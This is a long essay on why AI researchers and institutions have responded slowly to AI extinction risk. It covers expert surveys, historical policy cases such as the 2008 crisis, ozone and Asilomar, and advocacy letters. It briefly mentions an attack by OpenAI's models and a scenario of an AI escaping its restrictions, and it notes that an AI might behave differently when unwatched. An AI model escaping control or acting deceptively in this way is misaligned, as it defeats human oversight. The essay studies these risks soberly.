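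The events of 2014 show how hard it is to separate the effect of a message from that of its messenger. Bensinger, then working at MIRI, recalled that an article by Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI had a negligible impact, while Musk's remarks had a huge one. A tweet can't contain much argument, so this looks like an effect of salience, though Hawking was famous too, so fame alone doesn't explain the difference. A reader also pointed out that Musk was reacting to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's academic book from a university press, and Bensinger agreed that the book had been extremely important. Musk may have drawn people's attention to a subject they could then read about in Bostrom's book.

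### A subject colleagues avoided

David Krueger, who now runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, has spent about twelve years arguing with other AI researchers about the risk of extinction, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He recalls that when *Superintelligence* came out, researchers often brushed it off as "philosophy". Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, had begun speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, and Krueger thought this should have ended the claim that no serious expert was worried. But the people around Krueger dismissed Russell as part of an older school whose methods predated machine learning.

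By 2016, people mocked Krueger less and were more polite. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work, on computer vision for example. If he asked whether they were worried, they usually said "not really". Krueger felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult and changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

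Krueger is not a neutral source, since he thinks none of the criticisms of Bostrom's book were very good. Still, the strangers' reaction would be odd if they had studied the argument and found a mistake, because researchers usually enjoy telling a colleague why he is wrong.

One of Bensinger's readers, who had tried to raise large-scale risks at a big technology company's AI lab, similarly reported that mentioning AGI safety was a faux pas even over lunch. It distracted people, implied that their work was harmful, and made the speaker sound like someone with the wrong politics. This reader concluded that most engineers take their moral cues from their peers, so better arguments would have little effect. Another reader attributed the silence to the AI winters, which had made talk of AGI sound like talk of nuclear fusion, with its long history of broken promises.

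Bensinger hoped that one person speaking bluntly would sometimes be enough to lead others who were quietly worried to speak up. Something like this happened in September 2026. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly gave his own estimate, and the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading labs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found these people through its own contacts, and many of them worked on safety. They had probably been worried for years, and may mostly have become more willing to say so publicly.

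### What researchers answer when asked

A confidential survey avoids some of this social pressure. Müller and Bostrom received 170 answers from 549 people they approached in 2012 and 2013. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machines would be "extremely bad", which Müller and Bostrom described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe.

The four groups they polled gave very different answers. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 18% among those from a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek professional association. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, which pulled the overall average up. Its members were committed to returning AI research to the goal of general intelligence. They were familiar with the danger and gave it the highest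 probability, yet they still favoured the research, so unfamiliarity can't explain their choice.

People who thought the subject was nonsense may not have replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer it, calling it a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 others who hadn't replied, but only three then did, too few to show what the rest believed.

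AI Impacts has since run four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. This struck Bensinger because he saw nothing like that level of concern when researchers talked in public. The next survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, according to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*.

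OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner. The typical date for an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2059 to 2047, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On these figures, a vivid demonstration of AI's abilities shortened researchers' timelines without making more of them fear the worst outcomes. Some of the fall in concern may reflect a change in the sample, because the 2022 survey drew on authors from two conferences and the 2023 survey drew on authors from six publication venues.

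AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces this wording. The median answer in 2023 was 5%, but the share of people who answered more than 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across versions of the question, which suggests that many had no settled view.

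Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replied to its critics in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust its methods were. If others stayed away for Dietterich's reason, the results overstate concern. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and those people might worry less.

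AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people (about 10%) replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. As Portfolio reports, respondents' median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and the average was about 18%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues.

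The researchers gave these answers a year and a half before the public learned of the attack by OpenAI's models, so that attack can't have caused their estimates to rise. The increase came without a disaster to remember, which counts against the strongest version of the salience explanation, although by then everyone in the field had used chatbots and seen them improve.

Another large survey seems to point the other way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reported that her team at University College London had asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their worries and found that most did not seem concerned about an existential threat. Both surveys could be right, because a researcher may put extinction at 10% when asked for a number but name something else when asked what worries him. Low salience would produce that kind of gap.

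The probabilities researchers give in surveys may not reflect what they believe. One reader of Bensinger's later essay argued that many researchers distrust abstract arguments so much that they don't consider extinction at all, and that they write down a figure only to finish the survey. That would explain why someone can estimate a 10% chance of extinction and go back to work.

In the most recent poll, taken in early October 2026 after the alarm of September, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small, but repeating the questions a year later would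 help show whether the concern had lasted.

### Whether familiarity causes concern

Bensinger's explanation implies that researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments better. Field asked his 111 experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. Two of these were scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

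| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field's summary of the study misleadingly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. His results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, and that at least 37% knew a little about it or more. Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with technical terms from their own field. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. Not knowing a safety term is therefore weak evidence that someone has never thought about the danger.

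People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who were not. But the relationships were weak. The strongest correlation Field reports between familiarity and these beliefs is −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in the answers. It is between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people can always turn off such an AI. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best known of the four ideas, had almost no relationship with any of the beliefs.

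Ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the study. They knew the terms from their work. Their average agreement with the statement about the off switch was 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 among academics. Some of the overall correlation probably comes from this small group.

The direction of causation is also uncertain, since some people make AI safety their career because they already find the danger plausible. In a 2021 survey that Bensinger cites, 91% of researchers working on long-term AI questions gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a sample of 44 people. A reader compared relying on this result to polling philosophers of religion, most of whom believe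 in God, to learn what philosophers in general think.

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements for his survey. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers prefer introductory texts written by people in their own field, with more technical content and less philosophy. That is useful to writers, but it doesn't show that such texts change researchers' minds.

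Field tested persuasion more directly. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages and compared their beliefs before and after reading. The passages were a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect on beliefs.

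Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage if the groups were equal. Because the answers varied so widely, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes smaller effects easier to detect, but could still miss a modest one. The result is good evidence that five minutes of reading does not convert most sceptics, but it doesn't show whether a course or a long conversation would.

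### Whether researchers reject the arguments on their merits

Many researchers may know the case well enough and find it weak, as Garfinkel did with the classic arguments. One of Bensinger's readers said the existing arguments were not very strong, and that effective altruists widely accepted them because the people who joined the discussion were already convinced. He wanted arguments that started from present computer systems. Another reader had read most of the introductions Bensinger recommended in one of his lists. He found many of them old, long or vague, and thought they contained "a lot of assumptions and handwaves". His reaction counts against Bensinger's belief that any one of the introductions was more than sufficient.

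Field's results also show that researchers disagreed with specific premises. Only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. One participant objected that his passage extended a trend line without considering that progress might level off. A safety researcher would have to answer that objection with evidence.

The low estimates of danger from the most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey might seem to support this view too. These researchers knew a great deal about AI but had not necessarily studied the arguments about its dangers, and their estimates would deserve more weight if they had.

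Rejection of the argument for danger can't fully explain why people seldom put safety first. About half of the respondents in the newest AI Impacts survey put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and nobody who sincerely gives that estimate has rejected the argument. Rejection is a better explanation for those who gave very low estimates, though some of them may never have examined the argument.

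### How an experiment could tell

A better experiment would assign familiarity at random. Half of the researchers would spend a few hours learning the argument for AI risk and the best objections to it, and the others would spend the same time on an unrelated AI topic. If the first group became more worried and stayed so six months later, that would show that familiarity increases concern. If people who could restate the argument accurately were no more worried than before, that would support the view that researchers reject it on its merits. The organisers would also have to track dropouts, because irritated sceptics might leave first.

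Other versions could test the remaining explanations. To test whether the resemblance to science fiction matters, an experimenter could give some researchers the argument as a story and others the same argument as an engineering report. To test professional norms, an experimenter could tell half the researchers that 51% of their peers had put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, then see whether they became more willing to raise the subject with colleagues.

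If answers vary about as much as they did in Field's survey, a comparison of two groups needs around 560 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a point. AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 researchers in its latest survey, so a survey of that size could include this comparison.

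## The view that institutions are slow to act, and the case for hope

An official who becomes worried about AI usually needs a legal mandate, a budget and the agreement of several other agencies before acting, whereas a researcher can change what she works on within a week. The institutional inertia explanation is that such requirements stop organisations from acting on a danger even when the people inside them believe in it. The case for hope is that organisations do act once they can see a danger, and that AI will give visible warning signs before anyone loses control of it.

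### How organisations leave a danger alone

Legislatures mostly create agencies to deal with things that have already gone wrong, so a new danger may not be any agency's responsibility. An official who takes it up anyway is spending money she was given for something else, and another agency may accuse her of interfering in its work.

When several agencies could act, each may wait for another. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of *n* agencies could prevent a disaster by paying a cost *c*, and each of them loses *v* if nobody does. If every agency stays idle with probability *p*, an agency has no reason to prefer acting to waiting when

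*c* = *v* × *p*ⁿ⁻¹.

The right side is what an agency expects to lose by waiting, since it suffers only if all the others stay idle too. The chance that nobody acts is *p*ⁿ. If an agency would lose a fifth as much by acting as it would from the disaster, two agencies both stay idle 4% of the time, and ten all stay idle about 17% of the time. Adding agencies therefore makes a rescue less likely. This result depends on the agencies not talking to each other. If they did, they could solve the problem in a single meeting by giving one of them the job.

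Officials also have little personal reason to prepare for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an official who serves for four years has about a 96% chance of leaving before it happens, so ignoring it will usually look like good judgement. But if 25 officials in a row ignore it, there is about a 63% chance that it happens during one of their terms. If an official spends money on precautions and no disaster happens, she can't easily show that they were necessary.

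People have to answer for this year's results. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis, found that pay at every level of financial firms, from the boardroom to the mortgage broker, too often rewarded quick deals without proper regard for long-term consequences.

### The 2013 study of past risks

MIRI commissioned Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to study how policy-makers had handled earlier dangers. It promised in advance to publish their whole email exchange.

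They identified six features of AGI that a useful historical case should share. The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time, when the world has very little experience of it. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination and a lot of careful preparation. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit everybody.

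Climate change turned out to be a poor analogy for AI risk, although Muehlhauser had listed it among the failures of elites a few months earlier. Its worst effects fall on poor people in poor countries, so a policy-maker who neglects it is mostly risking other people's lives. It is also very unlikely to cause human extinction. A leader who did little about climate change might therefore still try hard to prevent an AI takeover that would kill him too.

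Global coordination succeeded in eradicating smallpox, but that success gives little reason for optimism about AI. Smallpox had been killing people for thousands of years, and several countries had already eliminated it, so the campaigners knew what worked. Rich countries also stood to save money. In 1968, the United States was spending about $100 million a year on routine vaccination, which it could stop once the disease was gone everywhere.

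Sinick also looked at geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, but judged them too small to compare. Even the highest estimate he found, $30 billion a year, adds up to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion.

The financial crisis was the closest match to AI among the cases Sinick examined, though an imperfect one. Financial crises recur at unpredictable times, so this one was new mainly in its size. Preventing it would have meant coordinating many firms and agencies, mostly within one country. Some of the people involved received large bonuses for work that made it worse. But a recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many people in power, and those in power still failed to foresee the crisis and prevent it. Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers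 will handle AI well.

He thought senior officials had been overconfident and had neglected unlikely disasters. He also suspected a bystander effect. He expected people to leave the problem to others if they thought the risk was small, but someone who thinks AI will probably kill him unless he acts has a strong reason to act. The same is true in the volunteer's dilemma, where the chance that all ten agencies stay idle falls from 17% to 0.6% if acting does an agency only 1% as much harm as the disaster would.

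None of this should carry much weight, as MIRI stressed. Sinick based his account of the financial crisis on one book, by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. For the ozone layer, Sinick summarized the first 100 pages of another book. MIRI said it could not draw confident conclusions about its main questions, and it published early partly to get suggestions. Muehlhauser later gathered relevant passages from dozens of audiobooks, but he wrote under *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* that he was doing only the "collection" stage, not the "analysis" stage.

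### Brooksley Born's warning

Sinick's main example of an ignored warning was Brooksley Born's. In 1998 she headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small American regulator, and wanted to ask the public whether the government should change its rules for over-the-counter derivatives. These are contracts that two parties arrange privately instead of on an exchange, and their value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bundle of mortgages.

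Lawrence Summers of the Treasury reportedly phoned Born to say that 13 bankers in his office were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead, according to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*. *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes notes from a meeting that April in which Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin warned that the financial community was "petrified", and that the Treasury would publicly deny Born's agency's authority if she asked for comments. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, worried that the business would move to London. Nobody knows who took the notes, so the wording may not be exact.

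Born published her questions on 7 May. The market then had a notional value of $29 trillion, according to *Lessons Learned?*, a teaching case about the episode. (Notional value is the face value of the contracts, far more than anyone stands to lose.) Within hours Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission, announced "grave concerns". By June their agencies had drafted legislation to stop her from making rules.

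In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had made huge bets with borrowed money and derivatives, came close to collapse. The Federal Reserve organised a $3.6 billion private rescue. In October Congress and President Clinton responded by forbidding Born's agency to act for six months, so that other officials could study the matter. Born left the government in June 1999. A law passed the following year shielded these derivatives from almost all oversight, and their notional value rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008.

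Officials listened to Born and then overruled her, rather than ignoring her as Sinick wrote. Inertia explains this poorly, because the agencies opposed her questions within hours and drafted a bill within a few weeks. Born later attributed their opposition to some officials' faith in free markets and others' wish to keep the big banks happy. Rubin told the inquiry that he had not been against regulating derivatives, but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable. Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser, wrote in 1998 that without a better argument it sounded as if the Treasury wanted "to protect the traders from regulation". All of this fits better with the explanation that officials had competing goals.

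The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also found failures that look more like inertia. Its prime example was the Federal Reserve, which alone had the power to set careful standards for mortgage lending and did not use it. This counts against the theory that nobody was responsible for the danger. The Commission rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked authority, and said that where they did lack it, they could have asked for more.

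Born was a member of that commission, so its verdict on the episode is not independent of hers. After the crash, Greenspan maintained that regulating derivatives would not have prevented it, although he conceded to Congress that the crisis had exposed a flaw in his market ideology. In ABA Journal's *The Born Prophecy*, Born makes the more limited claim that the unregulated market made the crisis much deeper and more widespread. Born (2013) blames decades of deregulation, not only the decision to stop her.

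### Shulman's argument for hope

Muehlhauser credited Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, with the argument that visible signs will probably come before human-level AI, that elites who see them will probably take safety measures, and that those measures will then be enough. Muehlhauser said that his version of the argument was not deductively valid and that Shulman might not endorse its details.

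Even in 2013, there were good reasons to expect visible signs that advanced AI was coming. New ideas in AI often take years of small adjustments before they work well, and performance in areas such as vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly. People could also track how well AI systems were doing at improving AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom *Elites and AI* quotes at length, expected it to become fairly clear some time in advance, perhaps years, that machines able to compete broadly with humans were coming. Muehlhauser replied that he saw a more than 10% chance of no visible signs at all. That worry is less convincing since the attack by OpenAI's models.

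In his sketch, Muehlhauser cited the effective measures against asteroids and the large sums spent on climate change as evidence that elites respond to signs. He added that self-interest favours safety more clearly with AI than with the climate. Anna Salamon, another MIRI researcher, similarly argued that somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and conquered the world, whereas nobody profits if AI kills everyone.

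Sinick offered several more reasons for hope. Countries have built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used only two. Even people who care nothing for the distant future will want to prevent an AI disaster in their own lifetimes. Information about the danger is getting easier to find. He also thought powerful people tend to be the most rational and would become more so.

The nuclear record shows that leaders can avoid a catastrophe for decades, but people can look back on that record only because no all-out war happened. His own study also found that leaders made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and concluded that even a 1% chance of nuclear war would make their conduct a bad omen for AI. His claim about powerful people fits badly with Born's experience. In 1999 *Time* magazine put members of Clinton's economic team on its cover as "The Committee to Save the World",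 shortly after they had defeated her.

Sinick also expected people to check for risks more carefully than they had in the past. He said that Manhattan Project scientists had dismissed the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere without much double-checking. Readers of *Elites and AI* disputed this, since the physicists did make calculations before the first test, although their report dates from August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. If the physicists were more careful than Sinick thought, his example is weaker evidence that people have become more careful since.

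Muehlhauser replied that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning. For example, when the large fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed, everyone who mattered knew about it, yet the immediate response was to restrain the regulator who had asked about derivatives. Officials who already hold a view can take almost any event as support for it.

Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues that discussing superintelligence policy will be viable only after companies have deployed human-level AI, which he expects to make the subject politically urgent. He also warns that hasty nationalisation or botched regulation at that point could do lasting damage. If he is right, politicians may have little time between starting to listen and having to make the right decisions.

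The claim that the measures will be enough is the hardest part to defend. Muehlhauser suggested in a sketch that leaders could find good experts by simple rules, such as asking Nobel prizewinners. He also suggested that early AIs could help solve the safety problem and that arms races could be overcome. Christiano added that whenever people meet a control problem harder than any before, they will already have dealt with slightly easier ones where slightly less was at stake. He also argued that while control remains unsatisfactory, companies will gain about as much from improving it as from making their systems more capable.

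This works for faults that customers notice. A company loses sales if its AI deletes people's files, so it will fix that. It has much less commercial reason to check whether an AI that behaves well as a product would behave differently if it could get away with it. Christiano also listed ways things could go wrong. He thought humans were very unlikely to keep control of the economy once machines did nearly all the work, and he hoped serious observers would see this coming.

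Muehlhauser thought the measures would likely be insufficient. The cryptographer Wei Dai described how that could happen even if AI and AI safety both seemed to progress steadily. In his scenario, an AI eventually becomes intelligent enough to escape its restrictions, and elites respond to the signs with a "last-minute scramble" to slow research and find better methods of control, but they act too late to matter.

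Governments can also take real action that is far too small. The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction and by 1934 foresaw its use in explosives. By 1936 he had persuaded the British War Office to keep the patent secret, according to AI Impacts. This step was remarkably early, but it could not stop other physicists from making the same discovery, and nine years later the United States had atomic bombs.

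### Multiplying the three steps

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that there is a 90% chance of visible signs, an 80% chance that elites take serious measures if they see them, and a 70% chance that serious measures are enough. Each step sounds likely, but the chance that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504,

or about one in two. If the measures are no more than 50% likely to be enough, as Muehlhauser's doubts imply, the product falls to 0.36 even without changing the other two figures. An argument can be plausible at every step and still leave its conclusion less likely than not.

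The probability that everything turns out well is higher than 50%, because AI might be easy to control, in which case the world would be fine without special measures. If there is a 40% chance of a good outcome when the argument fails, the total is 0.504 + 0.496 × 0.4, or about 70%. Garfinkel, who thought it might be easy in practice to select for safe AIs, could accept every doubt about elites and still be fairly optimistic.

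On these figures, extra effort would help most at the weakest step, the chance that the measures are enough. Adding ten percentage points there raises the product from 0.50 to 0.58, while adding them to the chance of visible signs raises it to 0.56. The difference is small, but it grows as the weakest step gets weaker.

### The ozone layer

MIRI thought ozone depletion might be a global problem that policy-makers had solved surprisingly quickly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production.

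The treaty came thirteen years after the warning, but only two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Governments also signed it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The two-year gap is encouraging for someone who expects AI to give a clear and frightening sign a few years in advance, but the thirteen-year gap is more relevant for someone who expects only theoretical warnings.

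In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) compared the success of the Montreal Protocol on ozone with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which led to only modest steps. He attributed the difference partly to American self-interest. The Reagan administration was generally sceptical of costly environmental rules, but the ozone treaty's expected benefits to the United States exceeded its costs, and cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the country even if no other did so. Sunstein argued that even ending all American and Chinese greenhouse gas emissions would not greatly reduce the problem, because the gases accumulate.

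Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States supported controls on CFCs early and strongly but generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant to control CFCs but supported limits on greenhouse gases. If slowness were simply a feature of large institutions, both governments should have been slow to act on both problems.

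Daniel Magraw, who commented on Sunstein's article, thought it played down important differences between the two problems and put too much trust in cost-benefit analysis. But the technologist Bill Joy took hope from another example that supports acting alone, America's decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons were very hard to develop but would then be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy, so America made itself safer by not developing them.

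### Asilomar

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments of higher estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in 1976.

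In 2013, recombinant DNA was on MIRI's list of cases it still hoped to study. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the resulting case study, for which Katja Grace interviewed Berg, his fellow organiser David Baltimore, and others to check whether the familiar story was true. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) asked how closely the case resembled preparations for AI, including how new each concern was.

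One clear difference is that Berg's colleagues gave up only some months of work on a few kinds of experiment, at a time when the biotechnology industry had hardly begun. Another is that scientists could keep a bacterium in a sealed laboratory. Marken explains in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the thinking after Asilomar equated physical containment with safety, which no longer works for organisms that people intend to release, such as genetically modified crops. AI companies also intend to release most of what they build.

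The guidelines became looser over the following years as experiments went on without the feared accidents. That may mean the precautions worked, or that the danger was never very great, so Asilomar is good evidence that experts sometimes act on a warning, but not that their measures would be enough against a serious threat. It is also unusual. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two cases in which scientists called for a halt until they could meet and discuss the problem, though its author had at first thought of only one.

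### What the cases have in common

| Case | How visible the danger was | Cost of acting | Who had to act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 financial crisis | Born's warning and a fund's near-collapse in 1998 | High for banks that profited from the boom | Many firms and several agencies, mainly in one country | Little action before the crash |
| Climate change | Strong scientific consensus by 2001 | High across whole economies | Nearly every country | Modest steps under Kyoto |
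| Smallpox | Obvious for thousands of years | Modest, with later savings on vaccination | Nearly every country | Eradicated in 1979 |
| Cuban missile crisis | Obvious once it began | Loss of face and military position | Mainly two governments | No war, after many poor decisions |
| Asteroids | Visible only through telescopes | Low | A few space agencies | Searches found most of the largest ones nearby |
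| Ozone layer | A theory in 1974, a hole in 1985 | Low compared with the benefits | Many governments, few producers | Treaty in 1987, use largely ended |
| Recombinant DNA | Hypothetical | Some months of delay | A small field of biologists | Pause in 1974, official rules in 1976 |

The visibility of a danger is a rather poor predictor of how well institutions respond. Biologists paused their work over a danger nobody had seen, while governments have done much less about a changing climate that they can measure. The cost of acting is a better predictor. In the clear successes, precautions were cheap or soon paid for themselves, and the two clearest failures involved large costs for powerful industries. Having few decision-makers also seems to help, though smallpox shows that it isn't essential. These are only seven cases, and most were chosen by people already thinking about AI, so the pattern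 is only suggestive.

AI shares some features with both groups. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, so an agreement would need far fewer people than one on climate change. But those companies would lose much more from a serious pause than the biologists did from theirs, and they can lobby against it as the banks did.

Much also depends on whether one country can make itself safer by acting alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that American companies account for eight of those ten percentage points. Strict American rules could then cut the risk to about 2% without any other country's agreement, much as banning CFCs was worthwhile for the United States by itself. If foreign companies would soon build the same systems anyway, the same rules might cut the risk only to 8%, and, as with climate change, one country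 would achieve less by acting alone. Two officials who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to act, because one thinks foreign developers are years behind and the other thinks they are a few months behind.

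## What happened when safety advocates tried to persuade leaders

When advocates say they have convinced a leader, they may mean that the leader believes AI could be catastrophic, has said so publicly, or has given something up because of it. They mostly report public statements, such as signatures, because they can count those without knowing what a leader believes.

A legislator's signature on a petition is weak evidence of belief if signing has no political consequences. Suppose one legislator in five thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, and 90% of these believers and 60% of their colleagues would sign a harmless petition. Only 27% of the signers would then be believers. If legislators are instead asked to back a bill that their own party opposes, perhaps 30% of believers and 3% of the others will agree, and 71% of those who agree will be believers. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because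 15% of the legislators who decline to back the bill are still believers, not far below the original 20%.

### From *Superintelligence* to the statements of 2023

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached leaders largely through famous readers such as Musk and Gates. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a private meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about the technology. An open letter published around the same time called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Its signers included DeepMind's three founders and Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook.

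The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on AI was easy to sign because it did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down. Elon Musk signed it and gave the institute $10 million for research. Later that year he co-founded OpenAI.

The institute asked for much more in its second letter, published in March 2023. It called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. Stuart Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Musk, who registered a new AI company that same month. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of their companies announced a pause.

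Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of all three companies signed. *AI Safety Briefing*, a paper that advocates wrote for congressional offices, reports more than 695 signatories. LeCun did not sign, and few politicians did. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI by the end of 2024.

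The same three executives declined to pause for six months and then, within about ten weeks, endorsed a statement about extinction. That doesn't prove they were insincere, because a pause might only have helped a rival that ignored it.

### The appeals of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 campaigners published a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the ban would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists among the signatories Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Former officials can usually sign such a letter without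 having to carry out the ban or defend it to a president.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that over the past few years it had been "hard to convince most policymakers and companies" that they should do more than leave AI alone. People who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app. Anthropic had therefore asked for modest measures, such as making companies publish their safety procedures. Amodei conceded that stricter rules would have been hard to design well even if politicians had wanted them.

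He now thought the evidence was undeniable, mainly because one of Anthropic's own models was so good at finding security flaws. He asked for compulsory testing by outsiders and for a government power to block dangerous models. On his account, seeing what the models could do persuaded people after advocates had failed to. He may be right, but he runs the company that built the model and has reasons to stress how powerful it is.

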